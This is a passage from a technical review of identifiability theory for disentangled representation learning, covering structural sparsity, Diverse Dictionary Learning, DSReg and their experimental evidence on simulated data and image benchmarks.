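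Zheng and Zhang also tested how often random patterns satisfy structural sparsity. For each combination of the number of factors and the number of observed variables, they generated 50 patterns in which each entry had a 50% chance of being zero. Few patterns met the condition when the two numbers were equal, but the share that did approached 100% as the number of observed variables increased.

The trend arises because the chance that one factor's footprint lies inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ with m observed variables. Ten factors form 90 ordered pairs, so the expected number of violations is 5.1 with ten observed variables, 0.29 with 20 and 0.02 with 30.

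Adding observed variables also makes Darmois's construction less sparse relative to the true pattern. Suppose the film crew adds a second, different microphone for each pair of animals. The true pattern then has 12 nonzero entries. Darmois's construction can define its factors from only three of the six microphones, and the other three generally depend on all the learned factors, so its pattern has 6 + 9 = 15 nonzero entries.

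Zheng and Zhang argue that a photograph with millions of pixels and a dozen concepts will almost always meet the condition. But they use random patterns in which each connection between a concept and a pixel is drawn independently, and the connections in real photographs are not independent. If lighting affects every pixel, adding more pixels will not help, because the pixels affected by lighting will still include all those affected by any other concept.

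They ran simulations with twice as many observed variables as factors, 2,000 examples and 20 random seeds. The mean correlation coefficient was higher on structurally sparse data than on unrestricted data for every number of factors they tried. As in 2022, this compares different data sets. It is unclear whether the penalty matched the theorem this time. The paper describes a penalty on the forward Jacobian, with the same formula as SparseICA's, but follows the 2022 objective when there are no labels.

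On images of handwritten digits, the four learned factors with the largest standard deviations seemed to control line thickness, slant, the width of the upper part and height. These factors look easy to interpret, but nobody knows the true factors behind handwriting. Line thickness changes pixels all along the stroke, so it is another factor that people can name even though it is connected to many pixels.

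### When only some factors are sparse

The original theorem gives no guarantee for any factor if even one violates structural sparsity. Zheng and Zhang relax this requirement by dividing the factors into two groups. The stable factors are independent, keep the same distribution throughout the data and satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. The changing factors can affect every observed variable and depend on one another, but their distribution must vary with a known label, such as the time of day.

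To separate d changing factors as a block from the stable factors, d + 1 sufficiently different values of the label are enough. Structural sparsity then recovers each stable factor, and the sparsity condition no longer applies to the changing factors' connections. With 2d + 1 such values, the method can also recover each changing factor, provided that the changing factors are independent of each other at each value of the label.

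Suppose the crew records eight animals, two of them loud enough to reach every microphone. If only those two behave differently at different times of day, three suitable periods are enough to recover the other six, and five are enough to recover all eight. Methods that rely on labels alone typically need 17 periods and need all eight animals to change their behavior.

The weakness of this approach is that it requires the loud animals to be the ones whose behavior changes. An elephant that every microphone picks up but that behaves the same way all day fits neither of the theorem's groups.

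### Combining sparse mixing with changing domains

In *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), sparsity and changing distributions can both help identify the same factors. The paper assumes that the data come from several domains, such as different recording sites, and that the factors are independent within each domain but their distributions differ across domains.

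To see why earlier methods need 2n + 1 domains for n factors, take any two learned factors ẑⱼ and ẑₗ. Comparing domain u with a reference domain gives an equation of the form

0 = Σᵢ [ aᵢ(u) · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ) + bᵢ(u) · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ∂ẑₗ ]

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how the distribution of factor i differs between the domains. Each factor contributes two unknowns, the product of first derivatives and the second derivative. With 2n sufficiently different comparisons, the only solution is that they are all zero. No true factor can then depend on both learned factors.

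Sparse mixing reduces the number of unknowns. If a group of observed variables does not depend on certain factors, Li and colleagues can compare different values of those variables and remove terms from the equation. They then need about 2b + 1 domains, where b is the size of the largest block of factors they must solve for together. With ten factors and blocks of at most three, that could mean seven domains instead of 21. They also need at least as many domains as there are factors affecting the observed variables they compare. If every factor affects every variable, they cannot remove any terms and again need 2n + 1 domains, where n is the number of factors.

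The paper's VAE penalises the absolute values of the forward Jacobian, in line with the theory. The table shows its mean correlation coefficient on one synthetic data set, averaged over three seeds. iMSDA and iVAE are earlier methods that also use domain labels.

| Domains | Sparse VAE of Li and colleagues | iMSDA | iVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.756 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.881 | 0.807 | 0.706 |
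| 6 | 0.956 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| 8 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.881 |

Sparsity helps most when there are few domains, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues also trained their model without the sparsity penalty on the same data, which is a better test of sparsity than comparing different data sets. With enough domains, both versions scored around 0.95. As the number of domains fell, scores stayed stable with the penalty and declined without it.

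With only one domain, which is the setting of the 2022 theorem, both versions did poorly, although the penalty still helped. So if the data satisfied structural sparsity, penalizing the forward Jacobian was not enough to recover the factors in practice.

The model's results are less favorable on DCI disentanglement. With two domains, it scores 0.59, well above the β-VAE's 0.32 but far from perfect. With eight domains, the two models score almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.69.

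Li and colleagues also built an image generator on the same principle and trained it on faces with and without glasses. In their examples, an earlier generator changed a person's apparent gender when it added glasses, while theirs did not. Their generator scored 2.57 on the Fréchet inception distance, against 2.65 for the earlier one, where lower is better. This distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, not whether the model recovered their factors.

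### Noise that depends on the factors

The 2022 theorem assumes that there is no noise, and most methods that allow noise assume that it is unrelated to the factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the latter assumption. In its example, the latent factor behind a chest X-ray is the state of the patient's lung cancer. The depth of the patient's breath acts as noise, but the disease may affect breathing, and breathing changes many parts of the image at once. Those parts therefore remain correlated even among patients with the same state of disease.

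The proof has two stages. The first divides the observed variables into three blocks and shows that a model can separate the factors from the noise if the noise-induced dependence between the blocks is small enough. The learned factors may still be mixtures of the true ones after this stage. The second stage uses structural sparsity to separate the true factors, assuming they are independent. An observed variable now counts as connected to a factor if changing the factor changes that variable's probability distribution.

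This definition includes indirect effects, which could make the second stage hard to apply. If the disease affects breathing and breathing affects the whole X-ray, the disease is connected to every pixel, even if the tumour is visible in only a few. Its footprint then contains those of all the other factors, so structural sparsity fails.

In simulations that met the conditions, the method had a higher mean correlation coefficient than every method it was compared with. Removing the sparsity penalty or ignoring the dependence between noise and factors lowered the score on the same data. When the dependence is too strong for exact recovery, Li, Zheng and colleagues can only bound the error in recovering the factors as a group. They leave approximate recovery of individual factors to future work.

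## Partial recovery and two kinds of sparsity on image benchmarks

The structural sparsity theorem gives no guarantee when every observed variable affected by one factor is also affected by another. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* examines what a model can still recover in such cases, without labels or further limits on the mixing function. According to its main theorem, the model can at least separate groups of factors, such as those that affect two sets of observed variables from those that affect only one set. The paper also adds a penalty on dependence and a penalty on the code to the same image models, so the two kinds of sparsity can be compared directly.

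### Separating groups of factors

Suppose the film crew sets up some microphones by a river and others on the plain. Every river microphone picks up the hippo, the heron, the lion and the elephant. Every plain microphone picks up the lion, the elephant and the zebra. In a Venn diagram of the two sets, the hippo and heron are in the river set only, the zebra is in the plain set only, and the lion and elephant are in both.

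Structural sparsity fails here because the hippo and heron have the same footprint, as do the lion and elephant. The theorem accepts that a model may mix the animals within a region, but it limits mixing between regions. As in the proof of the 2022 theorem, each true factor has a learned partner. If I_K and I_V are the sets of factors that affect two groups of observed variables, K and V, the theorem makes three claims:

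- Factors in the intersection of I_K and I_V do not depend on the learned partners of factors in only one of the sets. The lion does not depend on the hippo's partner.
- Factors in only one set do not depend on the partners of factors in the intersection. The hippo does not depend on the lion's partner.
- Factors found only in I_K do not depend on the partners of those found only in I_V, or vice versa. The hippo does not depend on the zebra's partner, nor the zebra on the hippo's.

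The crew can choose any two groups of microphones and combine the results. Three microphones give a Venn diagram with up to seven regions, and the paper argues that each region can be separated from all the others. If every animal has a region to itself, the model recovers every animal.

### Three theorems and a missing assumption

The first theorem, on groups, keeps most of the 2022 assumptions: a smooth, invertible mixing function, minimal support, and "sufficient nonlinearity", which closely resembles varied derivatives. It also requires every combination of factor values to be possible.

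Under the same assumptions, the second theorem guarantees that the learned pattern of zeros matches the true one, apart from the order of the factors. This result was an intermediate step in the 2022 proof. It could help with interpretation, because the list of variables each learned factor affects is correct even when the factor itself is a mixture. The third theorem adds a condition on the pattern, called sufficient diversity, and guarantees element-wise recovery.

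All three proofs start by matching the two patterns of zeros, so a true factor can depend on another factor's partner only if the first factor's footprint lies inside the second's. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule for connections between observed actions and the latent factors they influence. The paper calls the result partial disentanglement because some pairs of factors may remain mixed.

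This rule proves the first and third claims about groups. The lion reaches the plain and the hippo does not, so the lion cannot depend on the hippo's partner. But it does not prove the second claim, because the hippo's footprint lies inside the lion's. For that claim, the proof assumes that the factors are independent, which the theorem does not list as an assumption.

The omission matters because a model could replace the zebra factor with the zebra plus some function of the lion. The number of connections would stay the same, since every microphone that picks up the zebra also picks up the lion. Requiring independent factors rules out this replacement, because the new factor depends on the lion.

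For the hippo and heron, even independence is not enough. Suppose that both are standard Gaussian, and that a model rotates the pair by an angle that depends on how loud the lion is. The two new factors are still Gaussian and independent of each other and of the lion, and the pattern of connections has not changed. But each of them now depends on the lion as well as on the hippo and heron:

| True factors | Partners they may depend on, according to the theorem | Partners they may depend on if all factors are independent |
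|---|---|---|
| Lion, elephant | Lion, elephant | Lion, elephant |
| Zebra | Zebra | Zebra |
| Hippo, heron | Hippo, heron | Hippo, heron, lion, elephant |

So a model can recover the shared factors as a group, but the factors found in only one set may still be mixed with the shared ones. This mixing would also make the factors hard to interpret, because someone who worked out what a rotated factor did while the lion was quiet would make wrong predictions when it roared.

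### Three nested microphones

Sufficient diversity allows some nested footprints. The simplest example has three microphones, each of which picks up everything the previous one does and one more animal:

| | Lion | Elephant | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone 1 | × | | |
| Microphone 2 | × | × | |
| Microphone 3 | × | × | × |

Structural sparsity holds for the lion because microphone 1 picks up only the lion. It fails for the elephant and the zebra because every microphone that picks up either of them also picks up the lion.

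Sufficient diversity requires that, for each factor, some set of observed variables meets at least one of three conditions:

1. The factor is the only one that affects a particular variable in the set and none of the others.
2. The factor is the only one that affects all the variables in the set except a particular one.
3. The factor is the only one that affects every variable in the set.

For the first two conditions, the variables in the set must together depend on all the factors. The third condition is structural sparsity.

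The zebra meets the first condition because it is the only animal that microphone 3 picks up and microphone 2 does not. The elephant meets the second because microphones 2 and 3 have only the lion and the elephant in common, and microphone 1 picks up the lion but not the elephant. The lion meets the third through microphone 1, which picks up no other animal.

By the third theorem, all three animals should therefore be recoverable, but this result also needs the missing assumption, because replacing the elephant with "elephant plus some function of the lion" leaves every zero in place.

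If the animals are independent, recovery does work, and Darmois's construction shows why. Microphone 1 depends only on the lion, so it determines the lion up to an invertible function. Among recordings with the same reading on microphone 1, differences on microphone 2 come only from the elephant. A recording's microphone 2 percentile within that group is therefore the elephant's percentile, or the same scale reversed. Repeating this step with microphone 3, among recordings that match on the first two microphones, recovers the zebra. This construction produced mixed factors in the earlier three-microphone example, but it finds the true ones here because the connections are nested.

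The same reasoning extends to other patterns. Once the learned and true zeros match, independence is enough to separate all the factors if no two footprints are identical. This casts doubt on the team's conjecture that sufficient diversity may be necessary without restrictions on the factors' distribution or the mixing function's form. Sufficient diversity is not enough when the factors are dependent, and it is stronger than necessary when they are independent. For example, suppose four microphones pick up factors {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {2} and {3}. Factor 1 meets none of the three conditions, but the last two microphones reveal factors 2 and 3, the second then reveals factor 1, and the first reveals factor 4.

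### Dense connections and cancellation

The team stresses that the true connections do not have to be sparse. The sparsity penalty applies to the learned model, and the theorem requires only that the factors have sufficiently different patterns of connections. With ten animals and ten microphones, one animal could reach every microphone while each of the other nine missed a different microphone. The Jacobian would have 91 nonzero entries out of 100 and still satisfy sufficient diversity.

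The paper contrasts this with earlier conditions, which it describes as enforcing sparse structures. That description fits anchor features, but structural sparsity already allows 90 of 100 entries to be nonzero. The advance is that one factor can now affect every observed variable, which could make the theory relevant to photographs in which lighting changes every pixel.

When the connections are this dense, the guarantee relies heavily on sufficient nonlinearity, which has two parts. The first requires the derivatives to vary enough. If a variable depends on five factors, its rows of the Jacobian must be linearly independent at some set of five points. According to the appendix, about five random samples are usually enough when the mixing function is smooth.

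This is too optimistic for some common kinds of nonlinearity. For example, a microphone might add two signals and then distort the total, so that x = a(z₁ + z₂) for some curved function a. However nonlinear a is, the microphone's row of the Jacobian is always a multiple of (1, 1), so it never gives the two linearly independent rows that the assumption requires.

The second part rules out cancellation that hides a true connection everywhere. Without this part, the learned model could have fewer connections than the true model, and their patterns of zeros might not match.

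A penalty on connections could then easily favour Darmois's mixed factors, which would need at most 55 connections in this example instead of 91. The appendix defends the assumption by noting that a neural network usually starts with a dense Jacobian, from which the penalty removes redundant connections. But choosing mixed factors that cancel real connections also lowers the penalty, and a dense starting point does not prevent this.

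### Simulations with and without the penalty

Each simulated data set had 10,000 examples and three to five dimensions, with a neural network as the mixing function. The team trained VAEs with a penalty on the Jacobian. To test the first theorem, they divided the observed variables into two groups and measured how well factors in one region of the Venn diagram predicted those in another. These R² values were much lower than the R² between the true and learned factors as a whole.

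This matches the theorem's prediction, but the reference value is a weak benchmark, since any encoder that keeps most of the information will have a high overall R². Running the same test on a model without the penalty would have given a better comparison. The test would also miss the rotation that depends on the lion, because the rotated factors are statistically independent of the lion.

The appendix has more informative results on recovering individual factors. This table combines several of its comparisons, all measured by mean correlation coefficient. The first four columns of scores come from data with sufficient diversity, and the last from data in which every factor affects every variable:

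| Factors | No penalty | Dependence penalty | Hessian penalty | OroJAR | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.732 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.805 | 0.779 | 0.512 | 0.458 |

The first two columns of scores are direct evidence that the penalty helps, since it raises the score by 0.11 to 0.15. The score rose quickly as the team increased the penalty from zero and then levelled off, so the result does not depend on a finely tuned setting. Adding noise to the observations lowered the score by about 0.01 at most.

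But roughly two thirds of the score difference between the diverse and dense data appears even without the penalty, so most of it reflects how hard the data are rather than how well the method exploits sparsity. The scores with the penalty are also well below 1. Some of the shortfall may come from harmless nonlinear stretching, which the paper does not separate from mixing.

The other two penalties also act on derivatives of the decoder. The Hessian penalty discourages interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another's value. OroJAR encourages the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular. The team concludes that both underperform the dependence penalty and that the gap widens with more factors. This is clearly true of OroJAR, which does worse than no penalty with four or five factors. But the Hessian penalty matches the dependence penalty with three factors and is only 0.01 behind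 with four, where its standard deviation is 0.04, so discouraging interactions works nearly as well as discouraging connections on these data.

### Two penalties on three image data sets

The main image experiment used three data sets with known factors. Shapes3D shows a simple object in a room with coloured walls and floor, Cars3D shows cars from different angles, and MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object. The team started from three existing methods: FactorVAE, the model for which Kim and Mnih devised their score; EncDiff, which uses a diffusion model; and DisCo, which uses a generative adversarial network.

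They trained three versions of each method. One was unchanged, one penalized the absolute values of the learned factors to encourage a sparse code, and one penalized the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries to encourage sparse dependence. Using two scores, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement, they made 18 comparisons, each based on three random seeds.

The dependence penalty had the best mean in 16 of them. These six include one that it lost:

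| Method and data set | Score | No penalty | Penalty on code | Penalty on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, Shapes3D | DCI | 0.484 ± 0.120 | 0.477 ± 0.152 | 0.575 ± 0.032 |
| FactorVAE, Cars3D | FactorVAE | 0.708 ± 0.026 | 0.501 ± 0.434 | 0.752 ± 0.040 |
| EncDiff, Shapes3D | DCI | 0.901 ± 0.050 | 0.891 ± 0.057 | 0.947 ± 0.005 |
| EncDiff, MPI3D | DCI | 0.676 ± 0.018 | 0.684 ± 0.020 | 0.667 ± 0.047 |
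| DisCo, Cars3D | DCI | 0.319 ± 0.031 | 0.294 ± 0.023 | 0.320 ± 0.003 |
| DisCo, MPI3D | FactorVAE | 0.396 ± 0.023 | 0.308 ± 0.031 | 0.410 ± 0.122 |

Most of the gains are too small to be convincing individually. Of the 16 gains over the unchanged methods, only FactorVAE's on Cars3D, in the second row, exceeds the standard deviations of both versions. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because if the penalty did nothing, each mean would be as likely to fall as to rise, and 16 rises out of 18 would be surprising. However, the comparisons are not independent, because both scores come from the same trained models. The penalty probably helps a little on average.

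The choice of method matters much more. On Shapes3D, switching from FactorVAE to EncDiff, with no penalty on either, raises DCI disentanglement from 0.484 to 0.901. On Cars3D, no version of any method scores above 0.32 on DCI, so the learned factors remain badly mixed by this measure. FactorVAE with the dependence penalty scores 0.752 on Cars3D by the more lenient FactorVAE score, but only 0.144 on DCI.

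The penalty on the code lowered the mean in 12 of the 18 comparisons. One of its worst results, a mean of 0.501 with a standard deviation of 0.434, may be due to a single failed run. Two runs that scored about 0.75 and one that scored 0 would give those figures, in which case the two successful runs did as well as the dependence penalty.

Unsurprisingly, a sparse code does badly on these images. Every room has a wall colour and every car has a viewing angle, so there is no natural sense in which most factors are inactive. The team relates its result to sparse autoencoders, which use sparse codes to analyse language models. The image benchmarks provide little evidence about that case, because a language model may represent thousands of concepts, few of which are relevant to any one sentence.

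The appendix also tries the Hessian penalty and OroJAR with FactorVAE on two of the data sets:

| Version of FactorVAE | Cars3D, FactorVAE score | Cars3D, DCI | MPI3D, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.708 | 0.135 | 0.599 | 0.345 |
| Dependence penalty | 0.752 | 0.144 | 0.639 | 0.384 |
| Hessian penalty | 0.321 | 0.082 | 0.506 | 0.254 |
| OroJAR | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.499 | 0.272 |

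Both alternatives do worse than no penalty on every score. On Cars3D, the standard deviations of their FactorVAE scores are larger than the means, which suggests that some runs failed there too. It is therefore hard to tell whether the penalties are unsuitable for these images or just difficult to train with.

To see what the factors meant, the team changed them one at a time or copied one from one picture to another. In the examples, EncDiff with the dependence penalty could transfer the wall colour of a room, the colour of a car or the rotation of the robot arm and leave the rest of the picture much the same. In a separate model of shoe images, the team named three factors gender, heel height and upper width. These factors look interpretable, but the team chose the names, and the examples do not include the same edits by a model without the penalty.

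### Whether the theorem explains the image results

The theorem defines footprints over the whole data set, which causes the same problem here as for moving dots. A car's colour and its viewing angle can each affect any pixel that a car ever covers. If the two footprints are identical, sufficient diversity fails. As *DSReg* notes, separating two such factors requires information beyond the pattern of connections.

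Shapes3D should be easier because the floor and the walls mostly occupy different parts of the picture, so their colours affect mostly different pixels. But the object's colour and its shape affect nearly the same pixels. Shape is also categorical, with values such as cube or sphere, whereas the theorem requires continuous factors.

If different footprints explained the gains, the penalty should help most on Shapes3D and least on Cars3D. The DCI results fit this prediction, with average gains over the unchanged methods of 0.046 on Shapes3D, 0.016 on MPI3D and 0.005 on Cars3D. The FactorVAE scores show the reverse order, with average gains of 0.018 on Shapes3D, 0.022 on MPI3D and 0.028 on Cars3D, although EncDiff had almost no room to improve on Shapes3D. With three seeds per model, neither pattern is reliable.

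The penalty may instead help by acting on each image separately, as Rhodes and Lee proposed. In a single image, changing a car's colour affects its whole body, while turning it slightly affects mainly edges and details. The L1 penalty can respond to this difference even if the two factors affect the same pixels over the whole data set. The benchmark results are therefore evidence that penalising dependence can be useful, but only weak evidence for this theorem.

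There may be no single correct answer for factors with identical footprints. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of an object's position, which can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by a distance and an angle. If the factors are allowed to be dependent, both descriptions are equally valid. People can understand either one, but a benchmark that labels position by horizontal and vertical coordinates would give a lower score to a model that learned distance and angle.

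## Choosing the sparsest rotation of a predictive model's representation

The nonlinear methods described so far search for sparse connections among all the models that fit the data. This can fail because some mixed solutions, such as Darmois's, are at least as sparse as the true one. *DSReg*, which Zheng, Klindt, Balestriero and Schölkopf published in October 2026, narrows the search by starting from a model that has recovered the factors up to a rotation, then choosing the rotation with the sparsest connections. Darmois's factors are generally not a rotation of the true ones, so the first stage rules them out.

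### Recovery up to a rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder but no decoder. It trains on pairs of related observations, such as successive frames of a video, and learns to predict the representation of one from that of the other. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every input the same representation. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

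Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when this recipe recovers the true factors. They assume that the factors are independent standard Gaussians and that each pair follows

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. Suppose the representation is exactly Gaussian and the two members of a pair are as close together as this allows. Then the representation is h = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

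Nonlinear functions of a factor are harder to predict than the factor itself. If a factor's correlation ρ with its value in the next frame is 0.9, the correlation for its square is only 0.81. Any coordinate of the representation is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations between frames are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, so only a purely linear coordinate has a correlation as high as ρ. In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear regression on the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true factors.

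Training can't determine Q, because a rotation changes neither the distances between representations nor their Gaussian distribution. Because the factors share the same ρ, they change at the same speed, and the covariances between successive representations are the same in every direction. If each factor changed at its own speed and the representation were still a rotation, these covariances would reveal the true axes.

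### The algorithm

DSReg leaves the trained encoder as it is and proceeds in four steps:

1. Whiten the representation, so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This turns any remaining linear mixing into a rotation.
2. Choose the observed variables and pick m anchor points from the data. (These have nothing to do with anchor features.)
3. At each anchor point, take the k nearest neighbours in the representation and predict differences in the observed variables from differences in h. The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Its table of coefficients, Bₐ, estimates the Jacobian at that point.
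4. Find the rotation R that minimises L(R) = (1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁, the average sum of absolute entries.

The new factors are Rh. If we stack all the tables Bₐ into one tall matrix, the last step is an orthogonal rotation to sparse loadings, an old method from factor analysis. The anchor points add information about how the loadings change from place to place.

The paper stresses that the method trains no decoder and never optimises reconstruction. This is true of the encoder's training, but each Bₐ is in effect a small linear decoder, valid near one point, and the method still needs the observations to choose a rotation.

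It also needs more neighbours than factors, since otherwise the regression can't determine every column of the Jacobian. The paper recommends 1.5 times as many neighbours as factors. With that setting, the mean correlation coefficient on a simulated data set fell only from 0.85 with 128 factors to 0.82 with 2,048. An unrotated mixture of 2,048 factors would score about 0.09.

### Why distinct footprints suffice

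The theorem replaces the L1 norm with a count of the Jacobian's nonzero entries, where an entry counts if it is nonzero on more than a negligible set of points. It makes three assumptions:

- The representation is a rotation of the true factors.
- No two factors have the same footprint. The paper calls this structural diversity.
- Derivatives do not cancel. If several factors affect an observed variable, no fixed weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to them is zero everywhere, unless all the weights are zero.

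Every rotation that minimises the count then recovers each true factor exactly, up to order and sign.

The proof compares a mixed solution with the true one. Because derivatives do not cancel, a factor that mixes several true factors affects every variable that any of them affects. As in the 2022 proof by Zheng and colleagues, one can pair each factor in the mixed solution with a different true factor that it contains. The former affects at least as many variables as the latter, so no rotation has fewer connections than the true solution.

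A mixed rotation cannot tie for sparsest. In a tie, each mixed factor's footprint would be no larger than its partner's. Of the true factors involved, one has the smallest footprint, and the mixed factor partnered with it also contains another true factor. That other factor's footprint would have to fit inside the partner's but could not be smaller, so the two footprints would be identical, which the second assumption forbids.

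Nested footprints are not a problem here, as they were for *Diverse Dictionary Learning*. There, a model could mix the lion into the zebra's factor and leave the lion's factor unchanged, but a rotation cannot mix in only one direction. If it mixes the lion into the zebra's factor, it must also mix something into another factor, which increases the count.

The method cannot separate two factors with identical footprints. If a hippo and a heron reach exactly the same microphones, every rotation of the pair gives two factors with that same footprint. These rotations are all equally sparse, so the method can recover only the plane that contains the two factors.

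Separating such factors requires other information. *SplitJEPA* (2026) starts from the same leftover rotation but uses pairs of observations that share part of their hidden state. If the pairs are varied enough, they separate the block of factors that stays fixed within each pair from the block that changes.

### Whether this is the weakest condition

The conditions in this literature form a chain. If every factor has an anchor feature, structural sparsity holds. Structural sparsity implies structural variability, the condition of Ng and colleagues that any two footprints differ in at least two variables. Structural variability in turn implies that the footprints are distinct. None of the implications runs the other way, as pairs of small footprints show for the last three conditions:

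| Footprints of two factors | Structural sparsity | Structural variability | Distinct footprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {1} and {1, 2, 3} | No | Yes | Yes |
| {1} and {1, 2} | No | No | Yes |
| {1, 2} and {1, 2} | No | No | No |

The sufficient diversity condition in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* also implies distinct footprints. It requires each factor to be the only one with a certain pattern of connections, and two factors with the same footprint would share any such pattern.

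*DSReg* suggests that its condition is the weakest of all structural conditions and possibly a necessary one. It is necessary for a method that uses only information about which entries are zero, because identical footprints always produce a tie. But the table ranks only the patterns of connections, and the theorems differ in many other ways.

A weaker condition on the footprints is enough for DSReg partly because it has fewer mixtures to rule out. The 2022 theorem has to rule out every smooth nonlinear mixture of the factors, while DSReg has to rule out only rotations, since the Gaussian assumption and the pairs of observations already exclude the others.

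Ng and colleagues also had only a rotation to resolve, and they proved that structural variability is *necessary* for linear mixtures of Gaussian factors. A weaker condition can suffice for DSReg only because its third assumption excludes those mixtures. Take footprints {1, 2} and {1} in a linear and a nonlinear version:

- Linear: x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. This is the earlier tie between word problems and vocabulary, in which the true Jacobian and its 45-degree rotation both have three nonzero entries.
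- Nonlinear, from the paper: x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂. The Jacobian [1 cos z₂; 0 1 + cos z₂] again has three nonzero entries. But the same rotation now gives four, and no other angle ties with the truth except those that reorder the factors or flip their signs.

In the linear version, both derivatives of x₁ are 1, so a rotation can make them cancel everywhere. In the nonlinear version, a fixed rotation could cancel 1 against cos z₂ only at a few points.

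The assumption fails whenever a single observed variable is linear in two or more of the factors that affect it, however different the factors' footprints are. Like the nonlinearity assumption of *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, it also fails for a microphone that distorts the sum of two signals. The paper proves that, within suitable families of functions, the assumption holds for almost all parameter values if it holds for at least some. This result doesn't help with these two kinds of mixing, because the assumption doesn't hold for any parameter values in either.

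The DSReg simulations tested how much nonlinearity the method needs, using observed variables that were part linear and part nonlinear functions of 8, 16 or 32 factors. When the variables were fully linear, the method returned mixed factors. The mean correlation coefficient passed 0.9 when the nonlinear share reached about 10%, and levelled off near its maximum at about 35%. The excluded region is therefore narrow, at least for the nonlinear functions in these simulations, but nearly linear data, which may include some test scores, would still fall within it.

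### Whether the first stage delivers a rotation

The first assumption may be the hardest to satisfy outside a simulation. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among independent factors that change by additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery, the reverse of linear independent component analysis. They also bound the recovery error when training falls slightly short, and this bound shrinks smoothly as the representation approaches the ideal.

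In their test on a simulated robot arm with two joints, a linear regression on the representation had an R² of 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, with ρ = 0.99. When they instead used frames from an arm carrying out a task, which did not fit this assumption, the true angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the representation, and rotating the representation can't fix this.

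Joint angles raise a further problem because they wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to factors on curved spaces, such as directions on a sphere. If the factors are uniform on a sphere and the model's target is the same sphere, the representation again recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. In the paper's experiments, a target with the wrong geometry distorted the factors.

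*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) questions whether training reaches the Gaussian target. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 representations that used only 48 of their 64 dimensions and optimised them to satisfy SIGReg. When used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted every batch as Gaussian. In encoders trained on photographs, the representations had a much lower effective dimension than the target Gaussian, and representations of ambiguous images were shorter. In the target Gaussian, length is independent of direction. Whitening can equalise the variances, but it does not generally remove a dependence between length and direction.

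### Tests on simulated factors

All of the DSReg experiments use simulated or rendered data. The first set tests only the choice of rotation. The team gave the algorithm an exact random rotation of 8 to 128 true factors, with exact Jacobians, and tried four patterns of connections, one for each row of the table above.

The mean correlation coefficient stayed close to 1 for the first three patterns at every size, even when footprints differed in a single variable, although more anchor points helped in this case. When two factors had identical footprints, the method mixed them but still recovered their shared plane almost perfectly. These results are good evidence for the theorem, which predicts both where the method should work and how it should fail.

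The next experiment ran the whole procedure, starting with an untrained encoder. Each observed variable depended on its own factor and all the earlier ones, so the sets of variables affected by each factor were nested. Recovery was near its maximum for every number of factors tested, with 20 runs each, while the unrotated representation still mixed the factors.

DSReg outperformed older rotation methods on another set of exact rotations. Its mean correlation coefficient was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for principal component analysis, 0.64 for both varimax and FastICA, and 0.65 for the unrotated factors. The three older methods used only the factor values, which were perfectly Gaussian and so contained no information about the rotation. DSReg fell short of 1 because, in some of the simulated worlds, the L1 norm was lowest at a slightly mixed rotation, even though the count of nonzero entries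 was lowest at the true one.

The varimax result is weak evidence about varimax as psychologists use it, because they rotate the loadings. The closest equivalent would be to apply varimax to the estimated Jacobians. A fairer comparison in the paper uses the same Jacobians for DSReg and a sparsity criterion adapted from Ng and colleagues. On a set of rendered rooms, DSReg scored 0.92 and the adapted criterion scored 0.76. On a set of simple shapes, the scores were 0.60 and 0.57, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

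### Tests on images

For images, the user has to decide what counts as an observed variable. In two of the image tests, and in the editing and control tasks below, the team used pooled pixels, which summarise patches of the picture, and fixed this choice before fitting the rotation. The footprints depend on this choice. Dense random projections of the observed variables, for example, blend the footprints together, and the paper reports that the method then fails.

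The table gives results for three image sets. R² comes from a linear regression of the true factors on the whole representation, and a rotation cannot change it. A single coordinate can't predict a factor better than all the coordinates together, so the mean correlation coefficient can be at most √R², shown in the last column.

| Images | R² | MCC before rotation | MCC after DSReg | Highest possible MCC |
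|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts of varying brightness | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
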